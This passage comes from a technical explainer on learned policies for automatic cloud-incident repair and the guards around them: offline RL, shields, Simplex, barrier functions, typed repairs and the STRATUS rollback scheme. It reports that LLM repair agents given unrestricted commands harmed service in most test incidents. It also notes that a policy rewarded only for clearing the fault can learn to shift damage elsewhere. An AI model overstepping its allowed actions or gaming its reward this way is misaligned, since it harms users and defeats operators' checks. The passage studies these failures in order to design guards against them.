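
With eight fault types, the policy based on averages had almost twice the cost of the rule it was meant to improve. A rule that only escalates never follows a strong repair with a weak one, so its log has no examples of that sequence. The learned model did much better because it could apply what it had learned about a repair to histories that had never occurred. Shani and Meek recommended that the model assume a repair can't fix a fault if the log contains no case of it doing so, except when the repair is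 calling a technician.

They also proposed a check that doesn't touch the live system. The operator runs the old rule inside the learned model and compares the predicted cost with the actual cost in the log. In the simulations the two were within 3% of each other. However, this tests the model only under the old rule, and Shani and Meek acknowledged that their simulator satisfied the model's assumptions. The model assumes that a repair can fail but cannot create a new fault, and that faults do not spread between machines, which rules out the danger of most concern here. Those two assumptions may be reasonable for search servers that answer separate queries, but the redirection of users in November 2026 broke both.

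### Two systems at Microsoft

Even a large log can be misleading because operators don't choose repairs at random. Suppose they restart most hosts with mild faults and move the virtual machines off most hosts with severe ones. In this invented example, migration is better for both kinds of fault, but the overall averages make restarting look more than twice as good:

| | Restarted | Migrated |
|---|---|---|
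| Mild fault | 90 hosts, 10 minutes down | 10 hosts, 8 minutes down |
| Severe fault | 10 hosts, 40 minutes down | 90 hosts, 30 minutes down |
| All hosts | 13 minutes | 27.8 minutes |

Deoxys, Microsoft's system for recommending repairs on unhealthy hosts, uses causal inference to correct for this. It learns only from records of past unhealthy events, and its goal is to minimise downtime and interruptions for virtual machines. It combines two techniques, double machine learning and a causal forest. Double machine learning first predicts the downtime y and the chosen repair a from the condition of the host, and then compares what the predictions left unexplained:

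effect = Σ(y − ŷ)(a − â) / Σ(a − â)².

Here a is 1 for migration and 0 for restarting, and ŷ and â are the predictions. In the example, the formula gives a saving from migration of 2 minutes on mild faults and 10 on severe ones. A causal forest divides the records into groups with different effects, so the recommendation can depend on the host. Neither technique works if operators always chose the same repair for a given kind of fault. If they had migrated every host with a severe fault, a − â would be zero for all of those hosts, and the formula would give no estimate. The correction also fails if operators based their choices on something the log doesn't contain, such as a phone call from a colleague.

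Nenya, which Microsoft built for the databases behind Microsoft 365, handles sequences of choices. In *NENYA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) criticised the usual two-stage approach, also used by Narya, in which one model predicts failures and then engineers or a bandit choose the repair. They argued that the two stages share too little information, so one of them often leaves out the cost of a repair or the state of the database. Nenya chooses an action directly from the state, and its training objective combines the cumulative cost of repairs with the failure rate. Most databases need no repair, so it filters those out first and then chooses repairs for the rest. (The paper calls this a cascade, which is unrelated to cascading failure.) Wang and colleagues reported that Nenya reduced both failures and repair costs compared with existing practice. Their evidence came from live experiments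 as well as offline ones, so it doesn't show that records alone would have been enough.

### Why a learner overrates repairs nobody has tried

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It moves each estimate towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′. The maximum causes trouble when some of the estimates are guesses. Suppose five repairs are missing from the log for some state, each is really worth 0.7, and the learner's guesses are typically off by 0.3 in either direction. The highest of the five guesses will average about 1.05, which is more than the reward of 1 for a perfect repair. The learner then prefers that repair, and the inflated value also enters the targets for earlier decisions.

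A live learner would try the repair, receive about 0.7, and correct its estimate, but an offline learner has no record of the repair to learn from. The actions missing from a recovery log are also not random. Operators avoid repairs they know to be dangerous, and the better they do this, the less evidence of the danger their log contains.

### Staying near what operators have done

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and others introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the error that the learner minimises. The version used for recovery in the most detailed recent study is

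L = L_Q + β(E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]).

- L_Q is the ordinary error, which measures how far the estimates are from their targets.
- E_π[Q(s, a)] is the average estimated value of the actions the new policy would choose. Minimising it lowers those estimates.
- E_D[Q(s, a)] is the average estimated value of the actions in the log. It has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression raises those estimates.
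- β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

If the policy chooses exactly as the operators did, the two averages cancel. If it favours an action that operators rarely took, the estimate for that action falls. The size of the fall is easy to calculate if L_Q is half the mean squared error and the learner can adjust each estimate separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − β(π(a|s) / μ(a|s) − 1),

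where π(a|s) is how often the policy chooses the action in that state and μ(a|s) is how often operators did. With β at 0.1, an action that the policy chooses half the time and operators chose 5% of the time loses 0.9. If operators never chose it, the estimate keeps falling until the policy gives the action up. A neural network can't adjust each estimate separately, so in practice the penalty on one action also affects others.

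Baseline bootstrapping applies the same caution by counting records. The designer sets a minimum number, and wherever an action has fewer records than that in a given state, the policy copies the operators' own frequency for it. It is free to choose only among the well-recorded actions. For example, suppose the minimum is 50 and the log contains 400 decisions in some state:

| Repair | Records | Operators' frequency | New policy |
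|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 240 | 60% | 0% |
| Shed load | 100 | 25% | 85% |
| Redirect | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Roll back | 20 | 5% | 5% |

In this example, load shedding has done better than restarting, so the policy gives it the whole 85% that the two share. The policy still redirects 10% of the time, even if most of those 40 redirections went badly. A common variant corrects this by letting the policy choose an action with few records less often than operators did, but never more often.

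The method guarantees that the new policy will probably not do much worse than the old one, and a higher minimum makes the guarantee tighter. But the guarantee assumes that the log describes the system as it is now, and that the designer can tell when two situations count as the same state. Two outages never produce identical readings on thousands of instruments, so the designer has to decide which differences to ignore. In a state with no records, the policy follows the old procedure. Software can do that if the procedure is a written rule, but if it was an engineer's judgement, the software has to call the engineer.

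### Judging a policy without running it

An operator will want to know how good a learned policy is before switching it on. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from a log that a different policy produced. The standard method multiplies each recorded result by an importance weight, which corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would have made the same choices:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × …

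Suppose operators restarted in 90 of 100 similar incidents and succeeded 60 times, and shed load in the other 10 and succeeded 8 times. The new policy would restart 20% of the time and shed load 80% of the time. Each restart gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each case of load shedding gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The estimated success rate is

(60 × 0.22 + 8 × 8) / 100 ≈ 77%.

Most of this estimate depends on ten incidents. If one more of them had failed, the estimate would have dropped to 69%. The problem is much worse for long incidents because the ratios multiply. If an incident takes ten decisions and the new policy always makes a choice that operators made half the time, only about one record in 1,024 matches the policy at every step, so a log of 8,000 such incidents would contain about eight useful ones.

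If operators never shed load, the log has no overlap with the new policy's usual choice, and weighting can't make up for the missing records. All 100 records would be restarts. Weighting them and rescaling the weights to average one would give the success rate of restarting, not of load shedding. Following a strict written rule causes this problem in every situation, because the same situation always leads to the same choice. Learning from records therefore requires variety in past decisions, which means someone had to take the risk of trying different repairs.

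Promising offline results can also mislead, as they did with Narya's soft reboots, which then failed live.

### A policy trained on 8,320 recorded repairs

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. They argued that the main problem in automatic repair is deciding whether to act at all, and they limited the false remediation rate (FRR), the share of decisions in which an executed repair failed or made matters worse. They used a fault-injection tool called Chaos Mesh to cause 11 types of fault in Train Ticket, a test application made up of 41 small services. The faults included memory shortages, network partitions and wrong clocks, and were always injected into one service at a time.

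The policy could choose one of 12 repairs, call a person, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. Four to six of the repairs suited each type of fault. The researchers ran each repair in an isolated copy of the system and reset the copy afterward. A repair counted as successful if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds. This gave 8,320 decision records from 1,664 incidents, with 70% for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

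The policy scores each proposed repair in three ways:

- Blast radius is the predicted share of services that the repair will disturb. A model estimates it from the map of which services depend on which.
- Reversibility is the predicted chance of undoing the repair in time, which a model learns from records of past rollbacks.
- Uncertainty is the amount of disagreement among five models that predict the result of the repair. Each of the five trains on a different random sample of the records.

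The policy rejects a repair if any of its scores is beyond a threshold that varies with the situation. Dai and colleagues keep the scores separate because a single number can hide an important difference. They gave restarting a database a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing a cache, though both repairs might have a 70% chance of success. The policy ranks the remaining repairs using results from the eight most similar past incidents and a value from conservative Q-learning. Another component then decides whether to carry out the top-ranked repair or call a person, depending partly on how busy the engineers are.

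In one example, a network partition cut off the payment service. Both the runbook (the written rule for each type of fault) and plain conservative Q-learning called for restarting the service, which risked corrupting payments in progress and spreading the failure to six other services. The full policy rejected the restart because the restart's irreversibility score of 0.59 was above the threshold of 0.55. It gradually closed the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds. The margin was only 0.04, so the policy would have allowed the restart if the rollback model had rated it slightly easier to reverse.

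### How much of the improvement comes from calling people

The full policy resolved more incidents than the runbook, and its FRR was 39% lower. But it escalated more than a third of its decisions to people, while the runbook escalated none. An escalation never counts as a false remediation, and if the person resolves the incident, it counts as a success. The last column below corrects the FRR for this by dividing it by the share of decisions that were not escalated.

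| Policy | Incidents resolved | FRR | Decisions escalated | Failures per executed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% | 18.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.778 | 0.138 | 49.5% | 27.3% |
| Constrained policy optimization, offline | 0.776 | 0.132 | 28.4% | 18.4% |
| Full policy without the risk scores | 0.731 | 0.201 | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Full policy | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% | 17.6% |

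When the full policy carried out a repair, it failed about 17.6% of the time, almost as often as the runbook's repairs did. The true figure would be slightly higher if the policy sometimes waited or did nothing. An operator could have kept the runbook, sent a random 36.5% of its decisions to people, and expected an FRR of about 0.116. To match the full policy's success rate as well, those people would have had to resolve about 83% of the incidents sent to them.

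Dai and colleagues controlled for escalation among the learned policies by tuning each one to escalate about 34% of decisions. At that rate, the full policy had an FRR of 0.114, compared with 0.148 for conservative Q-learning and 0.138 for constrained policy optimization. This is good evidence that their additions improve on other learned policies. But they didn't include the runbook, and the comparison with it matters most to an operator deciding whether to use a learned policy at all.

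### Does the budget control the policy?

Dai and colleagues called their limit on the FRR "a hard operational requirement", but their policy sometimes exceeded it. With a budget of 0.10, the measured rate was 0.112. With a budget of 0.05, it was 0.078, more than 50% over the limit. The policy stayed within the loosest budget, 0.20, with a rate of 0.162.

These overruns are consistent with the paper's bound, which allows the rate to exceed the budget by the sum of two errors, one in the estimated values and one in the off-policy evaluation. But Dai and colleagues didn't say how large these errors could be, so an operator can't use the bound to choose a budget. The bound also assumes that the log covers every combination of situation and action that the policy will meet. They acknowledged that nobody can verify this in practice and that their argument falls short of a formal guarantee.

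The training procedure has a more basic problem. It uses a multiplier λ, as in other constrained Markov decision processes, and at each step it adjusts the parameters θ (theta) of the value estimates to reduce

L_CQL(θ) + λ(average cost in the batch − budget).

The costs in the batch come from recorded decisions. Changing θ changes what the new policy would do, but not whether a past restart failed. The derivative of the second term with respect to θ is therefore zero, so the value estimates develop exactly as they would without a budget. For example, if the simulated operator's repairs failed in 18% of decisions, the procedure would measure an overrun of 0.08 throughout training. The multiplier would keep growing however safe the policy became, but it would have no effect on the value estimates.

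A working version needs a cost that depends on the new policy. The learner could subtract λc from each recorded reward before computing the targets, or train a second model to predict the cost of the actions the new policy prefers. The experiment's code may do something similar, because the budget did affect the results. Tightening it from 0.20 to 0.05 raised escalation from 18.4% to 48.2% of decisions, and failures per executed repair fell from about 20% to 15%. The budget may instead have affected the risk thresholds or the decision to call a person, but the published algorithm doesn't connect it to either. As published, the experiment is better evidence for filtering repairs and calling people than for learning under a constraint.

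### Where the records run out

The records in this experiment were also unusually varied, and so unusually good, because the simulated operator that made the training decisions chose at random a quarter of the time. Real operators don't pick repairs at random during an outage. Dai and colleagues could allow random choices because each repair ran in an isolated copy, where a bad one harmed nobody. Their work is therefore partly an argument for causing faults deliberately and using offline learning to train on the results.

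The isolated copies also left out the conditions that made the November failure so destructive. Each incident in them had one fault in one service, and the researchers looked for harm only within 60 seconds of a repair. The Teams failover could have counted as a success under that rule.

Dai and colleagues expected their five models to disagree sharply on new fault modes, which would lead the policy to call a person. They reported no results on fault types kept out of training, which would have tested this. In the closest experiment, they replaced the diagnosis in some test incidents with a random, usually wrong one. The FRR rose from 0.112 to 0.128 with 10% of diagnoses replaced, and to 0.151 with 30%. The policy still did better than the runbook, whose rate was 0.206 at the 10% level. But a wrong label on a familiar fault is an easier problem than a new fault, because the measurements and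 the effects of each repair still resemble the training data.

Disagreement between models also reveals only faults that look unusual. Five models that learned from the same routine gateway failures could all have predicted that redirecting users would work on 12 November. Conservative Q-learning would not have penalised such a common repair, and the records would have contained more than enough examples for baseline bootstrapping to allow it. Both methods keep a policy away from unfamiliar actions, but redirecting users was a familiar repair, and it spread the failure that day.

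## The case for a guard between the policy and the system

A designer can judge a repair by the condition it would leave the system in, rather than by how often it has worked before. In the earlier example of a hundred servers sharing 80 units of load, suppose one line of code blocks any restart that would push the remaining servers above 90% of their limit. The code then allows a restart only if it would leave no more than 11 servers out of service. With 14 already in maintenance, the others are at 93% of their limit, so the code blocks the restart of seven more, even if the policy's records contain a thousand successful restarts.

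People who favour putting a guard between the policy and the system doubt that anyone can find all of a learned policy's bad choices in advance. A policy that reads 50 instruments, each with only ten possible values, has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs, and a neural network's good behaviour on one input guarantees little about its behaviour on another. An engineer can completely check a guard as small as a single line of code, though deciding what the guard should check is the difficult part. The policy can be as large and opaque as its designers like, and retraining it doesn't change the guard.

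### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to derive a guard from a formal model. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. For example, G(running ≥ 2) means that at least two copies of a service must always be running. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the possible outcomes of each action, without their probabilities. An algorithm then works out which actions are safe in each state of the model.

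Take a service with three replicas (identical copies), of which two must always be running. The following model is invented:

- At the start of each minute, every replica is either healthy or suspect, which means that a health check has found warning signs.
- A suspect replica may crash during the minute, but a healthy one doesn't.
- The policy can restart one replica at the start of the minute, or wait.
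- A replica that restarts or crashes is down until the next minute begins, and is then healthy.
- At most one healthy replica becomes suspect per minute.

The algorithm always assumes the worst outcome that the model allows:

1. It marks the states in which every action could break the rule within the minute. Having two suspect replicas is such a state. Both may crash if the policy waits, and if the policy restarts one, the other may crash meanwhile.
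2. In the remaining states, it blocks any action that could break the rule or lead to a marked state.
3. It marks any state that now has no permitted action, and repeats the second step until nothing changes.

The unmarked states form the winning region, where the policy always has a safe choice.

| Suspect replicas | Wait | Restart a suspect replica | Restart a healthy replica |
|---|---|---|---|
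| 0 | Allowed | Not applicable | Allowed |
| 1 | Blocked, because a second replica may become suspect | Allowed | Blocked, because the suspect one may crash meanwhile |
| 2 or 3 | Outside the winning region | Outside the winning region | Outside the winning region |

When two of the three replicas are suspect, all three are still running, but no action can guarantee that two will keep running. The shield therefore has to intervene a minute earlier, when only one replica is suspect, by forbidding the policy to wait. A guard that only counted running replicas would act too late.

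Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to two litres can flow in per second, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Computing the shield from a game with 602 states took less than a second.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the policy can also rank actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. Both versions block an action only if, according to the model, that action could make a violation unavoidable. A shield that replaces unsafe choices has to stay in place after training, because the policy may still choose actions whose consequences were never part of its training.

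Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the water tank. The shielded learners never broke their safety rules, performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned faster. But the grid worlds were simple enough for the researchers to describe exactly, which nobody can do for a large cloud service. The size of the model can also be a problem. If a model tracks a hundred servers individually, each either healthy or suspect, it has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Counting only the suspect servers reduces this to 101, but that is good enough only if the servers are interchangeable.

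A more serious problem arises when the system departs from the model. If two replicas become suspect in the same minute, perhaps because they share a defect, the last assumption in the example is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The published algorithm counts any such departure as a win for the shield, because its proof covers only systems that fit the model, and the shield then allows every action. A designer could make the shield stop the policy and call a person instead, but would have to add that behavior.

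Some later shields, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn their model from data. The designer then doesn't have to write the model by hand, but the data won't include a new fault mode either.

### Handing control to something simpler

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs an advanced controller that runs the system most of the time with a trusted controller that performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks the system's state against a recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the system safe, and gives the trusted controller full control before the system leaves that region. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup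 based on the control laws of the older 747.

The monitor has to allow for everything that could happen before the trusted controller takes effect. Suppose a learned policy controls the hundred servers, which can carry 100 units of load. It decides once a minute and can bring in up to 8 units from other regions. Customer demand can grow by up to 5 units a minute. The trusted controller only sheds load, and shedding takes a minute to work. If the policy keeps control for one more minute, the load could rise by 13 units, and it could rise by another 5 before shedding takes effect. The monitor must therefore take control away from the policy whenever the load is above

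100 − 13 − 5 = 82 units.

If a hidden defect makes the servers lock up at 95 units, a policy that starts the minute at 82 units could reach that limit before the monitor's next check. The correct switching point would be below 77. The servers normally carry 80 units, so the trusted controller would always be in charge, and the operator would get nothing from the learned policy.

Simplex needs a less complete model than a full shield because engineers only have to analyse the system under the trusted controller and during the switch. But the trusted controller must work from every state in the recovery region, which is hard to guarantee for a fault that nobody has seen.

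### Guards on Google's cooling systems

DeepMind, Google's AI company, used similar safeguards when it let a learned system control the cooling in some of Google's data centres. In 2016 it reported that the system's recommendations, which people carried out, could cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In August 2018 it announced that the system was controlling the equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best combination that met the safety constraints.

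DeepMind described several layers of protection. The AI system discarded actions if it had low confidence in their predicted effects. It checked its chosen settings against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits. Operators could return the cooling to its ordinary rules at any time, and this happened automatically if the AI system violated a safety constraint. DeepMind also kept the AI system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some of the possible savings.

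The savings rose from 12% to around 30% within months. DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane later tried reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, and in 2022 DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13%. The developers reported all these figures themselves, and the figures measure energy, not how often the guards prevented harm. Still, they show that a heavily guarded policy can be worth running. Cooling is a relatively easy case because temperatures change slowly and the old rules remain an adequate fallback (what the system does when a guard refuses the policy's action). A recovery policy acts after something has already failed, and that failure may have disabled the fallback too.

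### Barriers on a power grid

Control barrier functions work on quantities that change continuously, such as voltage or the frequency of a power grid. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit, so h measures the remaining margin. In the definition that Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, use, the available actions must include some u that satisfies

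∇h(x)ᵀ (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here x is the state, F(x) is how it changes without control, and G(x)u is the effect of the action. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the margin can shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small.

Suppose a grid's frequency must stay above 59.5 hertz, and α is 0.5 times the margin per second. At 59.9 hertz, the frequency may fall by at most 0.2 hertz per second. At 59.6 hertz, it may fall by at most 0.05. If the inequality always holds, the frequency never reaches 59.5. A guard can enforce this by changing the policy's action as little as possible:

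minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to the inequality.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed such a guard for inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. If a power station suddenly stops, the guard adjusts each inverter's output to limit the fall in frequency. The ideal version keeps the frequency within its limits in a simplified model, but needs information from the whole network. The practical version uses only the frequency at each inverter and how fast it is changing. The researchers derived bounds on how far the frequency could then exceed its limits because of changing loads, measurement errors or delays in the guard's response. They also analysed what happens when an inverter has too little spare power to make the correction. Their guard supplements conventional controls, but a similar guard could also correct a learned policy's actions.

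The best-known use of barriers in learned emergency repair works differently. After a short circuit, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, wanted voltages to recover to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. Their policy could help by disconnecting up to 20% of the load at each of three points in the grid at each step. They added a barrier to the training reward:

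R = r − c × Σ 1 / (V − V_min)².

Here r is the ordinary reward, c is a weight, V is the voltage at each measured point, and V_min is the lower voltage limit at that moment. The penalty becomes very large as a voltage approaches the limit. It only influences what the policy learns, and nothing checks the policy's actions afterwards, so the penalty is not a guard.

The researchers trained the policy on a standard simulated grid with 39 buses, the junctions where power lines, generators and customers connect. The training set combined three fault locations with three durations, one of which was zero, meaning no fault. They compared the policy with one trained without the barrier. After a 0.15-second short circuit at bus 4, the ordinary policy left three buses below 90% at the half-second deadline and two below 95% at the last one. The barrier-trained policy met every deadline. It also did better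 after a short circuit at bus 7, where the training set included no faults. However, this was the same kind of fault in a new place, and the policy already measured the voltage and could shed load there. The result is encouraging for variations on a familiar fault, but it is little evidence about new fault modes.

The penalty in Vu and colleagues' formula can stay finite when the voltage crosses a limit, because the limit rises in steps. A voltage of 75% is above the 70% limit just before 0.33 seconds and below the 80% limit just afterwards. It is five percentage points from the limit both times, so the penalty is the same. The formula therefore doesn't support their argument that a policy with a finite expected reward almost never crosses the limits because crossing would make the penalty infinite. The ordinary part of the reward penalises low voltages, which may explain much of the policy's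 success. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that barrier penalties tend to make policies overly conservative.

Other researchers have added guards to learned grid control. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a controller in which a separate barrier module corrects the policy's actions. The barrier function is itself a neural network, so it loses some of the advantage of a simple guard. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a learned long-term planner with a check on each action. Malik found that learned policies without this structure broke down under stress and that methods concerned only with safety were too cautious. The combination kept the grid running longer, with lower peak loads on its lines, and also worked on grids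 it had not been trained on.

Barriers suit some cloud repairs, such as gradually admitting more requests while a queue shrinks. They are less suited to restarting a server or rolling back a change, because these actions are all or nothing and their effects may be abrupt.

### Restricting an agent to typed repairs

The guards described so far check actions from a known set. But repair agents built on large language models can write their own commands, which no designer can fully list in advance. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, instead gave such agents a vocabulary of seven repairs. Each is typed, meaning it has a defined target and a defined way to recover if it fails.

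| Repair | If the repair fails or the plan is abandoned |
|---|---|
| Restart a service | Repeat the restart |
| Drain traffic from a service | Restore the traffic |
| Restore traffic | Drain it again |
| Cut off an unstable dependency | Reconnect it |
| Limit the rate of requests | Remove the limit |
| Add or remove copies of a service | Reverse the change |
| Roll back a configuration | Restore the previous configuration |

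The agents write a plan in this vocabulary and send it to a microkernel, a small trusted program and the only part of the design that can change the running system. The microkernel checks that the agents have permission for each repair, that the repair affects only the permitted services, and that it doesn't conflict with another repair in progress. It also enforces rate limits. If it rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the agents can try again up to three times. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, need a person's approval.

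A separate algorithm decides which services a plan may affect. It uses traces, which record the services that each request passes through, to work out which services must restart together and in what order. It also finds heavily used services that must stop receiving traffic before a restart. These checks are needed because restarting one service can disturb many others. In traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, a restart typically affected 8 other services and at most 177.

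Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds. The main comparison used simulated incidents and a small test application that imitates a social network. The application ran on real software with injected faults.

| What the agents could use | Harmful, simulated incidents | Harmful, test application |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted commands | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
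| Typed repairs | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed repairs, with another agent reviewing each plan | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

A further test on the same application caused no harm in 100 incidents, but the true harm rate could still be a few per cent. The test covered five types of fault: failed containers, network partitions, processor overload, memory shortage and slow storage. The baseline of unrestricted commands comes from a separate set of incidents. The application had ten services and handled about 30 requests per second, so the tests provide little evidence about repairs that overload a large fleet.

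The simulation provides less support for a small, trusted guard. The typed repairs and the microkernel reduced harm from 77% to 24%, but the further drop to 4% came from a reviewing agent, which was another language model. A repair from the approved vocabulary can still be wrong for the situation. The harm measure also compares the service with its condition just before the first repair, when the fault is already present, so an agent that did nothing would score perfectly.

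Guarded repair was also sometimes slower than the automatic restarts built into Kubernetes, the software that ran the application. For most services, Kubernetes took about 10 seconds and the agents took about 23, mostly because of the language models. For services that received outside traffic directly, the times were nearly equal, at about 75 and 73 seconds. Bindschaedler concluded that the main benefit was safety, not speed.

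The microkernel also can't correct a bad map of dependencies. If the traces include only half of all requests, the algorithm finds only 46% of the links between services. The microkernel may then allow a restart that leaves out other services that also need to restart. The word "reversible" can also be misleading. On 12 November, moving users away from locked-up gateways was much like a drain in this vocabulary, but sending the users back would not have revived the previously healthy servers that had since locked up. Bindschaedler acknowledged that a reversible repair can do harm before anyone reverses it.

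### Undoing repairs that make things worse

STRATUS leaves its agents freer to choose commands and undoes the result if it is bad. In this system, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built for cloud services, language-model agents detect a failure, diagnose it and try to repair it. The guard measures the severity of the failure as

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

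where the operator sets the weights. A total crash counts as infinite severity. Each repair then goes through the following steps:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. Only one agent may change the system at a time.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. It keeps the repair if the severity is equal or lower, and otherwise undoes the commands in reverse order.

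Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. They proved that the severity after each completed or undone repair is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, which may not hold if a new fault occurs. To support this assumption, STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

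The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of the researchers' examples, installing a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and STRATUS brings it back to 15. Under the rule, this counts as no regression, but customers get worse service until the undo finishes. A bad repair in a fast cascade could affect many other servers by then.

Using the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, while the best competing agent solved 6. On another benchmark, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 problems, or 50%, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result is much weaker evidence of repair ability than it appears, because Chen and colleagues found that STRATUS benefited in eight problems from the injected fault disappearing when a container restarted. A restart wouldn't fix a lasting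 fault such as a wrong configuration.

The best evidence for the guard comes from removing parts of it on the 13 AIOpsLab problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, undoing failed ones | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed repair. This suggests that a guard can make an agent more effective as well as safer, although 13 problems is a small sample. The full version of STRATUS took more than 13 minutes on average, while the best competing agent took less than four. That delay may be acceptable for a fault confined to one service, but it would be too slow when the damage is spreading.

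### What a guard does to the policy behind it

A guard changes which states the policy has to act in. If the policy outputs a command to redirect users and the guard sheds load instead, the system enters a state that may never have occurred in the policy's training. The policy may then output the same command again, and the guard can keep overriding it indefinitely.

Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, found a loop like this in simulated driving. Their trained driving policy often got the car stuck, so they added a rule-based routine that took over and tried to reverse it out. The policy had never dealt with such interventions, so it tended to repeat whatever had got the car stuck. The researchers also retrained the policy with the recovery routine running, using a model of cause and effect to reward less risky actions. The table shows the average reward over 20 runs.

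| Version | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 92.4 | 56.6 | −48.0 |
| Original policy with recovery routine | −44.3 | −3.9 | −66.7 |
| Retrained policy with the same routine | 50.7 | 98.6 | −4.3 |

Adding the routine lowered the average reward on all three roads, but only the drop on the straight road was statistically significant. Retraining then raised the reward on all three, significantly on the straight road and at the T-junction. On the straight road, though, the retrained policy still did worse than the original policy without the routine. It also had 155% to 607% more collisions than the original, depending on the road. Fatima and colleagues attributed most of the increase to the recovery manoeuvres and considered the number of collisions too high for real use.

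These figures can't be used to predict how much a guard would reduce a policy's performance in a cloud service, because they come from one simulated town and the routine was unreliable. With the retrained policy, it freed the car in only 6% of attempts at the roundabout. A guard that refuses an occasional restart would also disturb a policy much less than a routine that drives the car for it. The experiment didn't test a policy that practised with the routine but without the cause-and-effect model, so it doesn't show which of the two helped.

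The general problem is likely to carry over, because any policy can perform badly in states that its training left out. Refusals that come with a reason, as in Bindschaedler's design, may help an agent that can use the reason to change its plan. A policy trained by reinforcement learning needs to train with the guard in place. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded learner can still find the best permitted policy, but their proof generally requires the learner to observe both the shield's state and the system's. If the guard is new, past incident records can't provide training with it, because they contain none of its interventions. The operator needs a simulator or a test system where the policy can train on failures with the guard running.

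## The case for training on more faults than history contains

Besides letting a policy practise with its guard, a simulator can supply the severe failures that incident records lack. In an earlier example, a learner needed about 300 days of live repairs to have a good chance of seeing one regional outage. In a simulator, engineers can cause the same outage every few minutes without interrupting anyone's service. This would avoid the circular problem that Luo and colleagues described, in which a learner has to behave unsafely to find out what is unsafe.

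Supporters of training on generated faults think that history contains too few severe failures and that those few are too alike. They would generate many more for training, of as many kinds as possible. They expect a policy that has handled enough variety to have a fair chance of handling the next failure, even if it is of a new kind.

### The training loop

Most of these methods repeat the same steps:

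1. Pick a fault, such as a broken network link, and choose where and when it strikes.
2. Inject it into a simulator or a test cluster, a small copy of the service that no customer uses.
3. Let the policy observe the system and act until the system recovers or time runs out.
4. Score the result, with a reward for recovery and a cost for side effects.
5. Reset the system, update the policy and start again.

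If the fourth step checks only whether the injected fault has gone, the policy can learn repairs that move the damage somewhere else.

The loop has to run many times. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained a controller for a simulated power grid for about 40 million steps. At five minutes per step, the usual interval in that simulator, this would be about 380 years of real operation. A test cluster leaves out less than a simulator because it runs the real software, but it can't be sped up in the same way.

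### Changing the system at random

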